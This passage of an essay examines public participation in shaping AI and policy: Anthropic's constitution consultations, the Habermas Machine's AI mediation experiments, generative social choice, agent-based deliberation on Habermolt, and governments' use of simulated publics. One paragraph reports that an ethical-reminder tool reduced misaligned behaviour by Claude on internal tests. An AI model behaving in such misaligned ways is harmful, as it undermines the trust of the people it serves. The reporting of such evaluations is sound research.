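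### How Anthropic wrote its current constitution

Anthropic published a very different constitution in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) generally favours cultivating good judgement over imposing strict rules, and explains why at length. Willison (2026) puts the text at over 35,000 tokens, which is very roughly 25,000 words. People could not vote on it as they voted on one-line statements in Polis, because its meaning depends on how the parts fit together.

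Askell and colleagues list several Claude models among the authors and thank external reviewers, of whom Willison counted fifteen, including two Catholic clergy. According to The Decoder, Anthropic sought feedback from experts in law, philosophy, theology and psychology, and from earlier Claude models. The models' comments may help find unclear passages, but they can't show what the public wants, for the same reasons that personas' answers can't.

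Anthropic continued the consultation after publication. Its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (May 2026) describes meetings with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company planned to talk to legal scholars, psychologists, writers and civic institutions next. It hoped the conversations "might inform" the constitution, the values it trains into Claude and the tests it runs.

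At one meeting, scholars of character formation discussed how a mentor can act as an external conscience, which led Anthropic to give Claude a tool that returned a short reminder of its ethical commitments. When experiments built the tool into Claude's decision process, misaligned behaviour became markedly less frequent on several internal tests, although Anthropic doesn't yet know how much of this came from the reminder and how much from the pause. This is a good use of consultation because the idea can be tested whether or not the scholars represent anyone. However, the scholars can't tell the company how many people would accept a rule, and none of these accounts describes a public vote on the 2026 text.

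### One country, a short exercise and no binding force

Claude's users live all over the world, but only Americans took part in the 2023 vote. This matters because the public constitution has no principles about not offending people from non-Western or less industrialised societies, while Anthropic's own constitution had four. The omission came even though one of the 21 opening statements was that the AI should respect non-Western perspectives. The public constitution does include accepting people of all races and religions, which partly overlaps with Anthropic's four principles.

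Huang and colleagues admit that the sample can't represent everyone the models affect. They chose the United States partly because several of them lived there and knew it well. They argue that organisers should always state which public they mean. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) adds that others can extend the method to larger populations or adapt it to particular communities. OpenAI's later study included more countries, but participants had to read English. Neither project tried to decide what a single model used worldwide should do when two countries want different things.

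The exercise was also short. Participants voted on about 38 of the 275 statements each and couldn't discuss them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that discussion could produce a more considered result, and they recommend more time and education, especially for people who know little about AI. OpenAI's participants ranked the responses to each prompt without weighing one principle against another. For example, they judged replies to requests for erotica without considering children's safety. Deliberative polls give people much more time to weigh such trade-offs, but they are expensive, and a company that revises its rules every few months couldn't hold one for each revision.

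The most serious objection is that the companies could ignore the results. The 2023 participants learned that their input would produce rules for training a chatbot, and it did, but they had no power over the models Anthropic sold. In *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project calls the work "necessarily imperfect" and hopes that communities and developers will build on it. Anthropic claims in its 2023 memo that the method increases transparency and accountability. The transparency claim holds up well, since anyone can read the principles and the researchers published the anonymised votes. Accountability would require someone outside the company who could object and get an answer.

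OpenAI has a better reason for keeping the final decision, which is that its reviewers considered risks participants couldn't see from single conversations, such as that a permissive rule might allow large-scale political manipulation. A public vote without that information could be a poor guide. But the company could explain the risk to participants and ask again. If they still disagreed, it could overrule them and publish its reasons.

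The blogger thezvi points out in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic's current constitution doesn't specify who must approve changes, even within the company. He accepts that it is too early to make amendments difficult, but proposes that Anthropic at least consult Askell and the latest Claude model about every change, and say so publicly if it overrules either of them. A company could likewise promise to consult a panel of the public about every change and disclose when it overrules the panel.

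## AI mediation among real participants

In AI mediation, a model merges and rewords participants' statements, and the participants judge each draft and can send it back with objections. By contrast, the Americans who voted on Anthropic's public constitution never voted on the principles that researchers made from their statements. The best-known example of AI mediation is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will reach agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

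### One round of the Habermas Machine

Participants work in groups of about five, and a round on one question takes roughly 15 minutes.

1. Each person privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model, called a reward model, predicts how each person would rank the 16 candidates, given what that person wrote.
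4. The system counts the predicted rankings as votes and keeps only the winner. In the main experiments it repeated steps 2 to 4, so that the group had several winners to compare.
5. The participants rate and rank the statements they see, and the same voting rule picks the group's favourite.
6. Each person privately writes a critique of it.
7. The models use the critiques to write and select revised statements, and the participants rank those too.
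8. The participants choose between the best initial statement and the best revised one.

Tessler and colleagues trained the reward model on rankings from earlier groups. It gives each statement a score r for each person, and the difference between two scores determines how likely that person is to prefer statement s to statement t:

P(s preferred to t) = e^r(s) / (e^r(s) + e^r(t))

If s scores one point higher than t, the predicted chance is 73%. The researchers found some evidence that their small, specially trained model did this job better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a large general-purpose model, working from a prompt.

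The voting rule, the Schulze method, compares statements two at a time. A statement wins if a majority prefers it to each of the others. The method can also choose a winner when majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Near-identical statements don't split the vote under this rule, which matters because one model wrote all 16 statements and some may be very similar.

The predictions in step 3 are simulated perspectives, since the reward model estimates what each participant would think of statements they haven't read. But the participants are present and cast real votes a few minutes later, which provides a check on the predictions that a fully simulated deliberation lacks.

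### What a wrong prediction can change

Suppose Maria, Fred and Joan discuss how the company's chatbot should answer the question about ending a pregnancy, and the model writes three statements:

- A: refer the user to a doctor.
- B: ask about her circumstances first.
- C: explain the moral arguments on both sides.

The reward model predicts Maria's and Joan's rankings correctly but reverses Fred's first two choices.

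| | Real ranking | Predicted ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Maria | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Fred | B, A, C | A, B, C |
| Joan | C, B, A | C, B, A |

B should win under the real rankings, because two of the three people prefer it to A and two prefer it to C. The predicted rankings contain one mistake about one person, which makes A the winner instead, by two to one against each of the others.

The participants can correct this mistake only if they see B. If the system runs the simulated election again and B wins, the group sees both A and B and ranks B higher. But the second winner might instead be a new statement, D, that the chatbot should decline to discuss the matter. Maria and Fred prefer A to D, so A wins the real vote. The vote is fair, but it shows only that the group prefers A to D. Nobody learns that B would have won, because it was discarded before the vote.

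Fred may write in his critique that the chatbot should ask about the user's circumstances, and the revised drafts will then probably include this. But he has to think of it himself, and the same reward model that misjudged him will also select among the revised drafts.

If the reward model made occasional random mistakes, the group would sometimes miss a slightly better statement. It would be worse if the model regularly mispredicted the preferences of certain people, such as those who write indirectly or in a second language. It would then keep filtering out drafts they would have liked before the vote, and no one could detect this from the votes.

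A company could test for this by adding one randomly chosen discarded draft to each group's ballot. If groups preferred it to the simulated winner about half the time, the simulated election would be no better than picking a draft at random. The company could also calculate this rate separately for different kinds of participants. It could also show Fred the top of his predicted ranking and let him correct it, though this would add some reading.

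### Results from the UK experiments

To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a generous bonus for statements the group liked. The other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer (126 words on average, compared with 105), but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers allowed for length. The experiment left out the critique stage. The machine's lead over these amateurs was modest, and it doesn't show that the machine would beat a professional mediator.

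The critiques improved the statements. In three further sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the initial one 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it merely because they had put work into it, so in another experiment everyone wrote critiques but only some of the revised statements used them. Groups ranked the statements that used the critiques higher.

Groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the difference between the shares of a group on each side of a question, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. The score rose by about 8 points on average. One person joining the majority raises the score of a group of five by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one person doing so in about every five groups. In the first set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

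When 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without a group statement, agreement didn't change. But in the rounds where the human mediator's statement won, opinions converged about as much as they did with the machine. The benefit may therefore come from having someone draft a common statement after hearing each person privately, which is called caucus mediation. The machine's advantage is that it can draft the statement within seconds, while the human mediators needed several minutes.

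The researchers used each statement's position on a scale between "agree" and "disagree" to estimate how much weight it gave to minority opinions. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions received 29% of the weight in the initial statements and 36% in the revised ones, probably because the people who disliked the initial statement wrote the most useful objections. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes the revised statements as tending to give minority viewpoints too much weight. Participants still moved towards the majority more often than away from it. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of the rounds that began with disagreement, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

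This measure captures only which side a statement leans towards. If Joan opposes a referral because a doctor once treated her badly, a statement can move towards her side without mentioning her reason. When outside judges compared the machine's statements with the human mediators', they found no significant difference in whether the statements included the minority view.

### The virtual citizens' assembly

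Most participants came from an online recruitment platform. To test the machine on a more representative group, Tessler and colleagues worked with the Sortition Foundation, which selects people for citizens' assemblies. They recruited 200 people who, as a group, matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. The assembly met online for an hour a week over three weeks in 2023, and every small group discussed the same nine questions.

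Agreement within groups rose again. Opinion across the whole assembly also shifted on five of the questions:

| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

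The evidence was clear for the first two and marginal for the other three. Opinions on Brexit didn't move.

Groups that never met moved in the same direction, so either the arguments for one side were better or something common to all the groups, possibly the machine, pushed them. The researchers checked whether the machine's statements leaned towards the positions that gained support and found no significant link, though with 200 people they could have missed a weak one. Everyone in the assembly used the machine, so the results also don't show how opinions would have moved in an ordinary discussion. The assembly also had no expert witnesses or study materials, which real citizens' assemblies usually provide.

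### Several statements instead of one

The company might want to know the main opinions, even if they conflict. Generative social choice produces a short list of statements that represents a population in proportion to its views. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method and tried it on abortion policy. Like the Habermas Machine, the method depends on predictions of how people would rate statements they haven't seen.

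Suppose 100 people have written down their opinions and the company wants five statements. The procedure has three steps:

1. The model looks for a statement that some group of 20 people would all rate highly. It tries to make the lowest rating in that group as high as possible.
2. The system matches the statement to the 20 people with the highest predicted ratings for it and sets them aside.
3. It repeats this with the remaining people until there are five statements.

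Fish and colleagues prove that the result satisfies a guarantee called balanced justified representation. If any 20 people would all rate some statement as capturing their view "excellently", for example, then at least one of them will be matched with a statement that he or she rates at least that highly. This holds for any statement that someone could write, including one the model did not generate.

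The proof starts from the moment when the system first sets aside one of the 20. All 20 were available until then, so the system could have chosen their shared statement. If it chose another, everyone matched to that statement must have rated it at least as high as the lowest rating the 20 gave their shared one. The member of the 20 who was set aside therefore got a statement they rated at least that high.

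The guarantee about one person in 20 applies to every possible set of 20. In a like-minded group of 40, at most 19 people can end up with something worse than the statement the group shares, because 20 such people would break the guarantee. A like-minded group of 19 has no guarantee. The company would need a longer list to protect smaller minorities, and a list that covers everyone may be too long to read.

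A prompt can't hold the opinions of a whole country. Fish and colleagues show that if opinions can follow any pattern, no procedure that looks at only an eighth of the people at a time can solve this problem efficiently. If opinions have some structure, which is a more realistic assumption, random samples give the guarantee with high probability, and the size of the samples doesn't depend on the size of the population.

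### How far the guarantee survives imperfect predictions

The proof assumes that the model predicts every rating perfectly and always finds the best statement. To measure how far real predictions fall short, Fish and colleagues had GPT-4o predict people's ratings on a seven-point scale. Its predictions were off by 0.93 points on average. When two people had rated the same statement differently, it correctly identified who had rated it higher 83% of the time.

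That is far better than the digital twins in the mega-study, whose correlation of 0.2 corresponds to about 56%. But this task was easier, because the participants had just described their views on abortion at length and rated four other statements about it. Predictions based on what someone has already said about the question, as in mediation, may therefore be much more reliable than predictions from a general record of their life.

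*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) extends the guarantee to imperfect models. As the errors grow, a group has to be larger and prefer its own statement by a wider margin before the guarantee protects it. The company can run the procedure without knowing how large the errors are, but then it won't know how much protection is left. The paper's procedure also lets the company limit the total number of words. A view held by nine people in ten then gets about nine tenths of the text, so that readers don't mistake a 90–10 split for an even one.

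Fish and colleagues tested their five abortion statements on 100 new people, chosen to reflect the US population by gender and 2020 vote. Three of the statements clearly supported legal abortion, one clearly opposed it, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but supported legal access in cases of hardship. After the participants rated the statements, the researchers assigned 20 people to each one so that people's average rating of their assigned statement was as high as possible. They did the same for five statements that GPT-4o wrote in response to a single request.

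| | Full procedure | Single request |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating, from 0 to 6 | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| Captures my view "exceptionally" | 54 people | 50 people |
| Captures my view "excellently" | 30 people | 28 people |
| Less than "well" | 1 person | 3 people |

In the often-quoted result, 84 of the 100 participants felt excellently or exceptionally represented by the full procedure. The figure for the single request was 78, so most of the success didn't depend on the full procedure. Its advantage was clearer when the researchers looked for groups whose members would all have been better served by a statement from the other list. A group of 20 would break the guarantee, but the largest they found had five people for the full procedure and nine for the single request. The test used only the statements on the two lists, so it doesn't rule out a better statement that appears on neither.

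Testing the list on new people shows that it represents more people than the original 100, but those 100 never saw the statements and couldn't object to them. For important decisions, Fish and colleagues propose that participants also write their own statements and vote on these along with the model's. The organisers would reject the model's list if any participant's statement had the support of a large enough group of people whom the list had failed to represent. A bad prediction could then do damage only if no participant had written the statement the list was missing.

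### Mediation without conversation

In BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, Henrik Skaug Sætra objects that people who write to a machine and never speak to each other aren't deliberating. He argues that disagreements and emotional reactions help people understand what others value, and the experiments didn't measure whether participants came to trust or respect each other more.

Tessler and colleagues accept that their method may miss some benefits of meeting in person, but it also prevents anyone from dominating the discussion, and people may write things they wouldn't say in front of strangers. Their experiment with 372 people who read each other's opinions doesn't settle what the method misses, because those people didn't have a conversation either. A better test would randomly assign groups to the AI mediator or to a moderated discussion, then ask them a month later what they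 think of the people who disagreed with them. The answer probably matters more to a town that has to live with the outcome of a planning dispute than to a company that only needs a rule for its chatbot.

### Approval and good judgement

The machine doesn't check facts, so a group may endorse a statement that is wrong. For example, if all five members of a group believe that a chatbot must by law report questions about abortion, the machine may include that mistake in a statement they all endorse. Tessler and colleagues say that ill-informed opinions can produce ill-informed statements, and they recommend using the machine within a larger process, which could include expert evidence.

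The participants' own reports suggest that people can approve of a group statement without changing their minds. In about 60% of responses, people said their view hadn't changed. Yet in about 67%, they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. People must have given both answers in at least a quarter of responses. Many people may have found the group statement better written or more complete than their own paragraph.

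Sætra also worries that people will examine a statement less critically if they think a machine is neutral. The outside judges did think the machine's statements were less likely than the human mediators' to express the writer's own opinion. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) calls for testing the quality of deliberation instead of user satisfaction. The company could, for example, ask factual questions before and after each session, or calculate the Deliberative Reason Index, as Flechtner did for his agents. Either measure could show whether a group had understood the question about abortion advice, but wouldn't prove that its decision was right.

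### Is agreement the right goal?

Palomo Hernández argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025) that the Habermas Machine's design overvalues agreement and reduces people to producing and rating opinions in private. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a related argument by Volpe that Habermas never held that deliberation should be steered towards consensus.

Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of where the group stands. This is possible, but the system selects statements by how much it predicts people will agree with them, so a vague, inoffensive statement could be chosen over a precise one that shows where the group disagrees.

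Whether this is a fault depends on the task. A statement that most people can accept is useful to the company, which has to give its chatbot one rule, and to people negotiating a contract, who need one text. For finding out what the public thinks, a list like the one from generative social choice is better than forcing people's views into a single paragraph.

Building on these criticisms, *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also demands that participants be able to trace, contest and reshape how a system represents them. The Habermas Machine lets them contest and reshape a statement by critiquing it. Tracing is harder, because Joan doesn't see the drafts the system discarded or the ranking it predicted for her.

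### Minorities in larger groups

In a group of five, one dissenter is a fifth of the group, and the model can easily take that person's critique into account. Summaries of large consultations are a harder test. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected opinions on ten questions from 3,000 people, had 4,500 people judge model-written summaries of them, and then compared 18 language models. The summaries represented majority opinions better than the opinions of people who considered themselves in the minority. The paper also warns that the order in which a model reads the contributions can bias its summary.

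The comparison of the 18 models used ratings from another model, DeliberationJudge, which was trained on human judgements to predict how people with different opinions would rate each summary. These predicted ratings are simulated perspectives too, and they correlate only moderately with people's actual ratings. If DeliberationJudge is less accurate for people with unusual opinions, its errors could account for part of the measured gap.

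Lower ratings from a minority don't necessarily mean that a summary is unfair. If 5% of people hold a view and the summary gives it 5% of the space, they may feel poorly represented even though the space is proportional. The company should check separately whether the summary mentions the view, describes it correctly and gives it a reasonable amount of space. It could ask ten people who hold the view to read the summary before anyone else uses it.

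The finding is a reason not to assume that the Habermas Machine's favourable result will hold for a thousand people. It doesn't contradict that result, which came from small groups, specially trained models and a measure of which side a statement leaned towards. Tessler and colleagues think that newer models could handle a thousand people. The final vote would scale up easily, because that many people could still rank four statements. But their critiques would run to tens of thousands of words, and the model would have to pick out the critiques that mattered.

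### Who would agree to take part

Everyone in the UK experiments had agreed to take part in a paid study and knew that an algorithm wrote the statements. In a real consultation, people who dislike the use of AI can stay away. *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) tested how the public might react by surveying a representative sample of 1,850 adults in Germany. Each person read descriptions of six tasks in an online deliberation, such as summarising arguments or checking facts. The researchers randomly described three of the tasks as done by an AI system and three as done by humans.

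People were less willing to take part when AI did the work, and they expected the deliberation to be of lower quality. The effect was smaller among those who saw more benefits in AI or tended to think of it in human terms, and larger among those who saw more risks. People were responding to short descriptions rather than deciding whether to attend a real event. Reading about humans and AI side by side may also have made them more conscious of the difference than a real invitation would.

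Even so, a small difference in willingness could distort the result. Suppose 40% of the public is worried about AI, and the company invites 1,000 people to an AI-mediated discussion. If 5% of the worried people and 10% of the others accept, the discussion will have 20 worried participants and 60 others, so only 25% of the group will be worried. Balancing the group by age and education might not correct this. The distortion would be especially harmful in a discussion of how a chatbot should behave, because the missing people are likely to have different opinions on that question.

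The company could recruit people before telling them which kind of mediator they will have, provided they can still withdraw once they know, and it could record who withdraws. It could also offer human mediation to anyone who prefers it. Either way, it should ask participants and a random sample of those who declined the same few questions about AI, to see how much the two groups differ.

### Letting agents take the participants' place

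There seems to be little published evidence on how AI mediation works outside paid experiments, when people come and go as they like. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public trial of a website where AI agents go beyond mediation and deliberate on behalf of their users. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on the answers. It can then join discussions without the user, write an opinion, propose group statements and rank those of other agents. The site uses the same voting rule as the Habermas Machine. By May 2026 it had 159 agents, which had written 2,404 opinions in 140 discussions.

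Users can correct anything their agent has written, and the site then recalculates the result. But the agents cast the votes, whereas participants in the Habermas Machine cast their own. If an agent misjudges Fred's ranking, the mistake affects the result until he notices and corrects it, and users may not know about most of the discussions their agents have joined.

Low and colleagues found signs that the agents don't represent their users' individual views well. They measured how similar the opinions in each discussion were, on a scale where 1 means practically the same. Similarity averaged 0.745 for opinions that agents wrote on their own and 0.649 for opinions written after the agent interviewed its user about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written without the user began with the same phrase. Longer notes about a user didn't make the opinions more distinctive. The size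 of the difference is uncertain because only 33 opinions came from interviews on the topic, and people who ask for an interview may already have more unusual views. Still, this result fits the digital-twin studies, where twins resembled each other too much.

The site emails users once a week about one thing their agent has done, to bring them back. A language model picks the action that seems most likely to misrepresent the user, based on the agent's notes. This is a sensible way to find mistakes, but an action that follows mistaken notes will look safe. The corrections also can't show how often agents are wrong overall, because the site doesn't choose the actions at random. Adding one randomly chosen action to each email would begin to provide that figure, as long as enough users answered.

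## Proposals to replace public consultation with simulated publics

The agents on Habermolt act for people who signed up and can correct them. A government could also simulate people without their knowledge. For example, a health ministry drafting a rule on what chatbots may tell users who ask about ending a pregnancy could use a simulated public in several ways, which differ in how much they leave for real people to do.

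| Use | What the ministry does | What real people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Rehearsal | Tries the draft on personas, improves it, then consults the public | Everything they would have done anyway |
| Filling gaps | Adds personas for groups that sent few replies | Supply the other replies |
| Stopgap | Asks personas because it has a week to decide and would otherwise ask nobody | Nothing, but they would have had no say anyway |
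| Full replacement | Asks personas and cancels the consultation it had planned | Nothing |

### Who proposes each use

Using simulated publics for rehearsal has the widest support. Some scholars of deliberative democracy argue that simulated discussions should complement real ones. New facilitators could practise on simulated groups. During an outbreak, a health official could use a model to write a debate about quarantine and travel limits within minutes, then send a summary to community groups and collect their comments within 72 hours. A concrete draft might help people respond quickly, but it might also steer them away from concerns the model left out. These scholars don't want models to choose policies or officials to defer to results nobody can inspect.

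*Digital Homunculi* (Špecián) proposes trying out democratic reforms on simulated people, because real experiments are slow, expensive and sometimes ethically risky. James He, a co-founder of Artificial Societies, which sells AI personas, hopes policymakers will consult a simulated society about policies that affect hundreds of millions of people, but wants them to talk to those people as well (quoted in Key, 2026, *It’s kind of like magic*).

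The Public Sentiment Institute, a small American polling firm, has already tried filling gaps in a poll by adding 114 AI agents to 373 real respondents, according to Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls*. The agents made up 23% of the combined sample. Adding them would shrink the poll's apparent margin of error from 5.1 percentage points to 4.4, but if their answers were off by 15 points, the poll's result would be off by 3.5. Established statistical methods for combining real and simulated respondents are safer than simply adding agents to the sample. Manoel Horta Ribeiro of Princeton told Key that these methods are "kind of like magic", but researchers have reported modest gains from them.

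The deliberation scholars would let simulated participants supply a missing perspective when little is at stake, for example in a class whose students all have similar backgrounds. They oppose using simulated participants as a substitute for trying to recruit marginalised people. The OECD's *Mapping the risks and challenges of using AI for citizen participation* mentions that simulated citizens might represent future generations, who can't be recruited, when governments make long-term policy.

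Ben Warner argues for using simulated publics as a stopgap. He was the British prime minister's chief adviser on data during the COVID-19 pandemic and later co-founded Electric Twin, a company that simulates audiences. In Government Transformation's *Permission to go*, he recalls working on a green industry plan that raised many questions on which the government had no survey data and no time to collect any. The deliberation scholars similarly suggest simulations for local governments that can't afford a citizens' assembly.

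Aaru, a New York company, comes closest to proposing full replacement. One of its founders predicted in 2024 that no traditional poll would exist by the next general election. Another claimed that its simulations predict people's behaviour more accurately than a business can by talking to its customers. Both claims are about polling and market research. The OECD describes replacing public consultation as a temptation for governments, but doesn't name anyone who advocates it.

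### What pollsters, campaigns and governments were doing

Companies sell simulated responses mainly for market research. Aaru, which investors have valued at $1 billion, has clients including EY and McDonald's. Established polling firms have also entered the market. YouGov bought Yabble, an early seller of simulated responses, in 2024, and Savanta now offers "Virtual Personas". Qualtrics and Ipsos are developing simulated panels.

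In March 2026, Axios reported that most people trust their doctors and nurses. The article didn't at first disclose that the finding came from opinions simulated by Aaru's AI agents. 50+1, a poll aggregator, excludes simulated results, partly because its statistical models can't measure how much information they contain.

Political campaigns say less about their use of simulated voters. A Democratic pollster told Silver Bulletin that any campaigns using them were keeping very quiet about it. Aaru claims that clients use its technology to select candidates. Prime Radiant, a British opinion research company, told Key that it was building a tool for a mayoral election that would suggest what canvassers should talk about on each street. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies campaign technology at Syracuse University, told Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, that a few Senate campaigns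 might experiment in 2026. She expects wider use in the 2028 presidential election.

There is even less public evidence about governments. Key repeats a 2025 report in the *Spectator* that Morgan McSweeney, then chief of staff at Downing Street, was experimenting with synthetic voters. Electric Twin has good connections in government, and recently appointed Simon Case, a former head of the civil service, to its ethics board (UKTN, *Former head of the civil service joins British AI startup*, 2026). Warner still finds it hard to sell to the British government, and blames procurement rules. Prime Radiant's co-founder offers a different explanation, that policymakers don't yet find simulated opinion credible.

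eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) claims that governments increasingly use AI to predict how communities will react to policies, but doesn't name one that does. In the OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*, a review of 50 projects in 22 countries, "simulation" means something else. It covers tools such as one that Helsinki used to show residents how three streets might look without cars. Governments may be simulating citizens privately, but the public record contains little more than one reported experiment and some sales pitches.

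### The case for simulating the public

Surveying people has become harder and more expensive. The response rate for phone surveys by Pew, an American research organisation, fell from 36% in 1997 to 6% by 2018, according to Schneier on Security's *Using AI for Political Polling* (2024). One company charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people, according to QOSHE's *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys* (2026). Simulated answers cost far less and arrive the same day.

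Supporters can also argue that consultations measure public opinion less accurately than a mediocre simulation would. Suppose the ministry's country has 10 million adults and 60% of them support the draft rule. Opponents are more motivated, so four in every 1,000 of them reply to the consultation, while only one in every 1,000 supporters does. The ministry receives 16,000 replies against the rule and 6,000 in favour, which puts support at 27%, about 33 points too low. A silicon sample with an error of 14.5 points, the average in one of Verasight's tests, would be off by less than half as much.

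This is a good argument against treating a consultation as a poll, but counting supporters is only part of a consultation's purpose. If the rule requires chatbots to refer users to a doctor, and one clinic replies that its patients wait six weeks for an appointment, that reply could change the rule, however many people sent the opposite opinion.

Reading the replies is expensive too. The OECD reports that the British government holds about 600 consultations a year, and that one with 30,000 replies takes 25 analysts three months to process. AI can reduce this cost without replacing the public. The government's own tool, Consult, finds themes in people's replies and could save an estimated £20 million and 75,000 hours a year. In a trial, it sped up the work but was poor at detecting themes it had missed.

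The argument for simulation is stronger when officials can't consult the public. Warner points out that the Treasury can't test its measures in public because they affect markets. Key describes a related problem with the British budget: ministers seem to leak proposals to see how people react, then appear to retreat from policies they never announced. A simulation would let officials test a measure in private, though they couldn't check its answers against real ones until they had announced the measure.

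Warner's company, Electric Twin, claims 96% accuracy, which means little unless we know how it was measured. Some outside evidence supports its accuracy. *AI synthetic audience matches human polling in study* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on a comparison led by researchers at the London School of Economics and New York University, in which Electric Twin's results closely matched those of online panels with 7,755 British participants.

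### How many real concerns a rehearsal anticipates

A ministry that rehearses a consultation mainly wants to know what people will object to. In *Augur*, Khedar, Malhotra and Karn (2026) tested a system they built at PayPal for this purpose. Augur reads documents describing a change to a product or policy, creates personas of the people the change would affect, and has them post and reply to each other for several rounds before it recommends what to do.

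The researchers collected 50 real changes whose results were already known. For 16 of them, they found a record of how the public reacted at the time. Four language models judged what share of the real concerns Augur's personas had anticipated. The models weren't told whether a text was real or simulated.

| Judge | Real concerns anticipated |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 67% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80% |
| Qwen3-32B | 86% |
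| Gemma-3-27B-it | 90% |

These figures are encouraging for rehearsal, but they probably overstate the share of real concerns Augur would anticipate. The record of real concerns was about as complete as press coverage, and journalists tend to report the most obvious objections. Suppose the press mentions ten concerns about the ministry's rule and the personas anticipate eight of them, or 80%. If people have 15 other concerns that went unreported, and the personas anticipate three of those, the true figure is 11 out of 25, or 44%.

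For the same reason, Khedar and colleagues couldn't calculate how many of the personas' concerns were false alarms. A concern missing from the press might still have been real. None of the judges scoring the match were human, and their scores differed by 23 points. The models may also have memorized some of these episodes from their training data. Opus 4.8 correctly identified what happened in 84% of the 50 cases when given only the decision's title.

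Augur was much less useful for predicting whether the public would object at all. Its personas reacted in the same direction as the public in 11 or 12 of the 16 cases, depending on the judge. Always predicting opposition would have been right in 11 cases.

The researchers also tested whether reading the simulation helped models predict what happened to each change, such as whether the organisation went ahead with it, revised it or delayed it. Accuracy rose by an average of 5.5 percentage points across four models, just short of the 6-point threshold for success the researchers had set in advance. GPT-5.2 improved from 46% to 66%, while Opus 4.8 fell from 84% to 80%. When GPT-5.2 ran the whole system, it recommended extra measures to limit harm in 80% of cases, although that was the correct answer in only 20% of cases.

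So the ministry could use such a system to list possible objections, but shouldn't use it to decide what to do about them. Khedar and colleagues similarly recommend using Augur to find groups that a team might have overlooked, with a person responsible for the decision. Before paying for personas, the ministry could ask the same model for a plain list of likely objections, since the simulated discussion would add nothing if that list were as good.

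### Suppose the simulation were perfect

Better models might remove all of these errors. If the ministry's simulation produced exactly the reply that each adult in the country would have sent, the ministry could learn everything it would have learned from a consultation without holding one. But the people it simulated would still lose something by not being consulted.

Maria never authorised the simulation to represent her. Sending a reply is a choice, and she might have preferred to sign her church's letter, or to say nothing because she thinks the ministry shouldn't regulate the subject. Even if the simulation predicts her choice correctly, she hasn't made it. The ministry could even use a perfect simulation to find out how many people object to being simulated.

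She also can't contest how the ministry represents her. It might count her reply as support when she accepted the rule only for users under 18. In a real consultation, she could compare the ministry's summary with what she wrote and complain. If she doesn't know that her simulated reply exists, the ministry can misread even a perfect prediction without anyone noticing.

People who take part in deliberation often learn about the issue, and some come to trust politics more or feel more able to influence it. In South Korea's deliberative poll on nuclear reactors, a third of the panel made up their minds. The government could have used a perfect simulation to find out what those people would decide, but the people themselves would have remained undecided and learned nothing about the arguments.

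Taking part may matter for trust in government more widely. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), a brief by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, cites an OECD survey in which 69% of people who felt they had a say in government decisions reported high or fairly high trust in their government, compared with 22% of those who felt they had none. A simulation that nobody knows about can't make people feel heard. The figures don't prove that having a say creates trust, though, since people who already trust the government may be more likely to feel heard.

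People who respond to a consultation can also hold the ministry to account. If 16,000 people object and the ministry goes ahead anyway, they can demand an explanation, talk to a journalist or vote against the government. Simulated objectors can't do any of this, and unless the ministry publishes the results, only its own staff know about the objections.

### Polls and politicians also speak for people

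Defenders of simulation can reply that a poll of 1,000 people also represents the views of millions who weren't asked. Those millions didn't authorise the poll, can't correct it and learn nothing from it. If these failings made it wrong for officials to look at a simulation, it would be wrong for them to look at polls too.

That reply is a sound objection to a complete ban. Silver Bulletin argues that polls are still different because they collect new information from people, while a silicon sample is only a model's prediction of what a poll would find. The difference matters for today's simulations, but a perfect one would predict the poll correctly and could replace it. Even then, it couldn't replace public consultation, because a ministry that polls 1,000 people about its rule gives everyone else no chance to reply.

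Elected representatives also speak for people who didn't choose them, but those people can influence a representative in ways they can't influence a simulation. Maria may have voted against her member of parliament, who still votes on laws that bind her, but she could take part in the election, she can write to her representative, and she can help to vote them out next time.

A better version of the argument is that the minister remains accountable and uses the simulation only as advice. This is fair as long as she presents the decision as her own. If she answers criticism by saying that the public supported the rule, she is claiming a public mandate she does not have.

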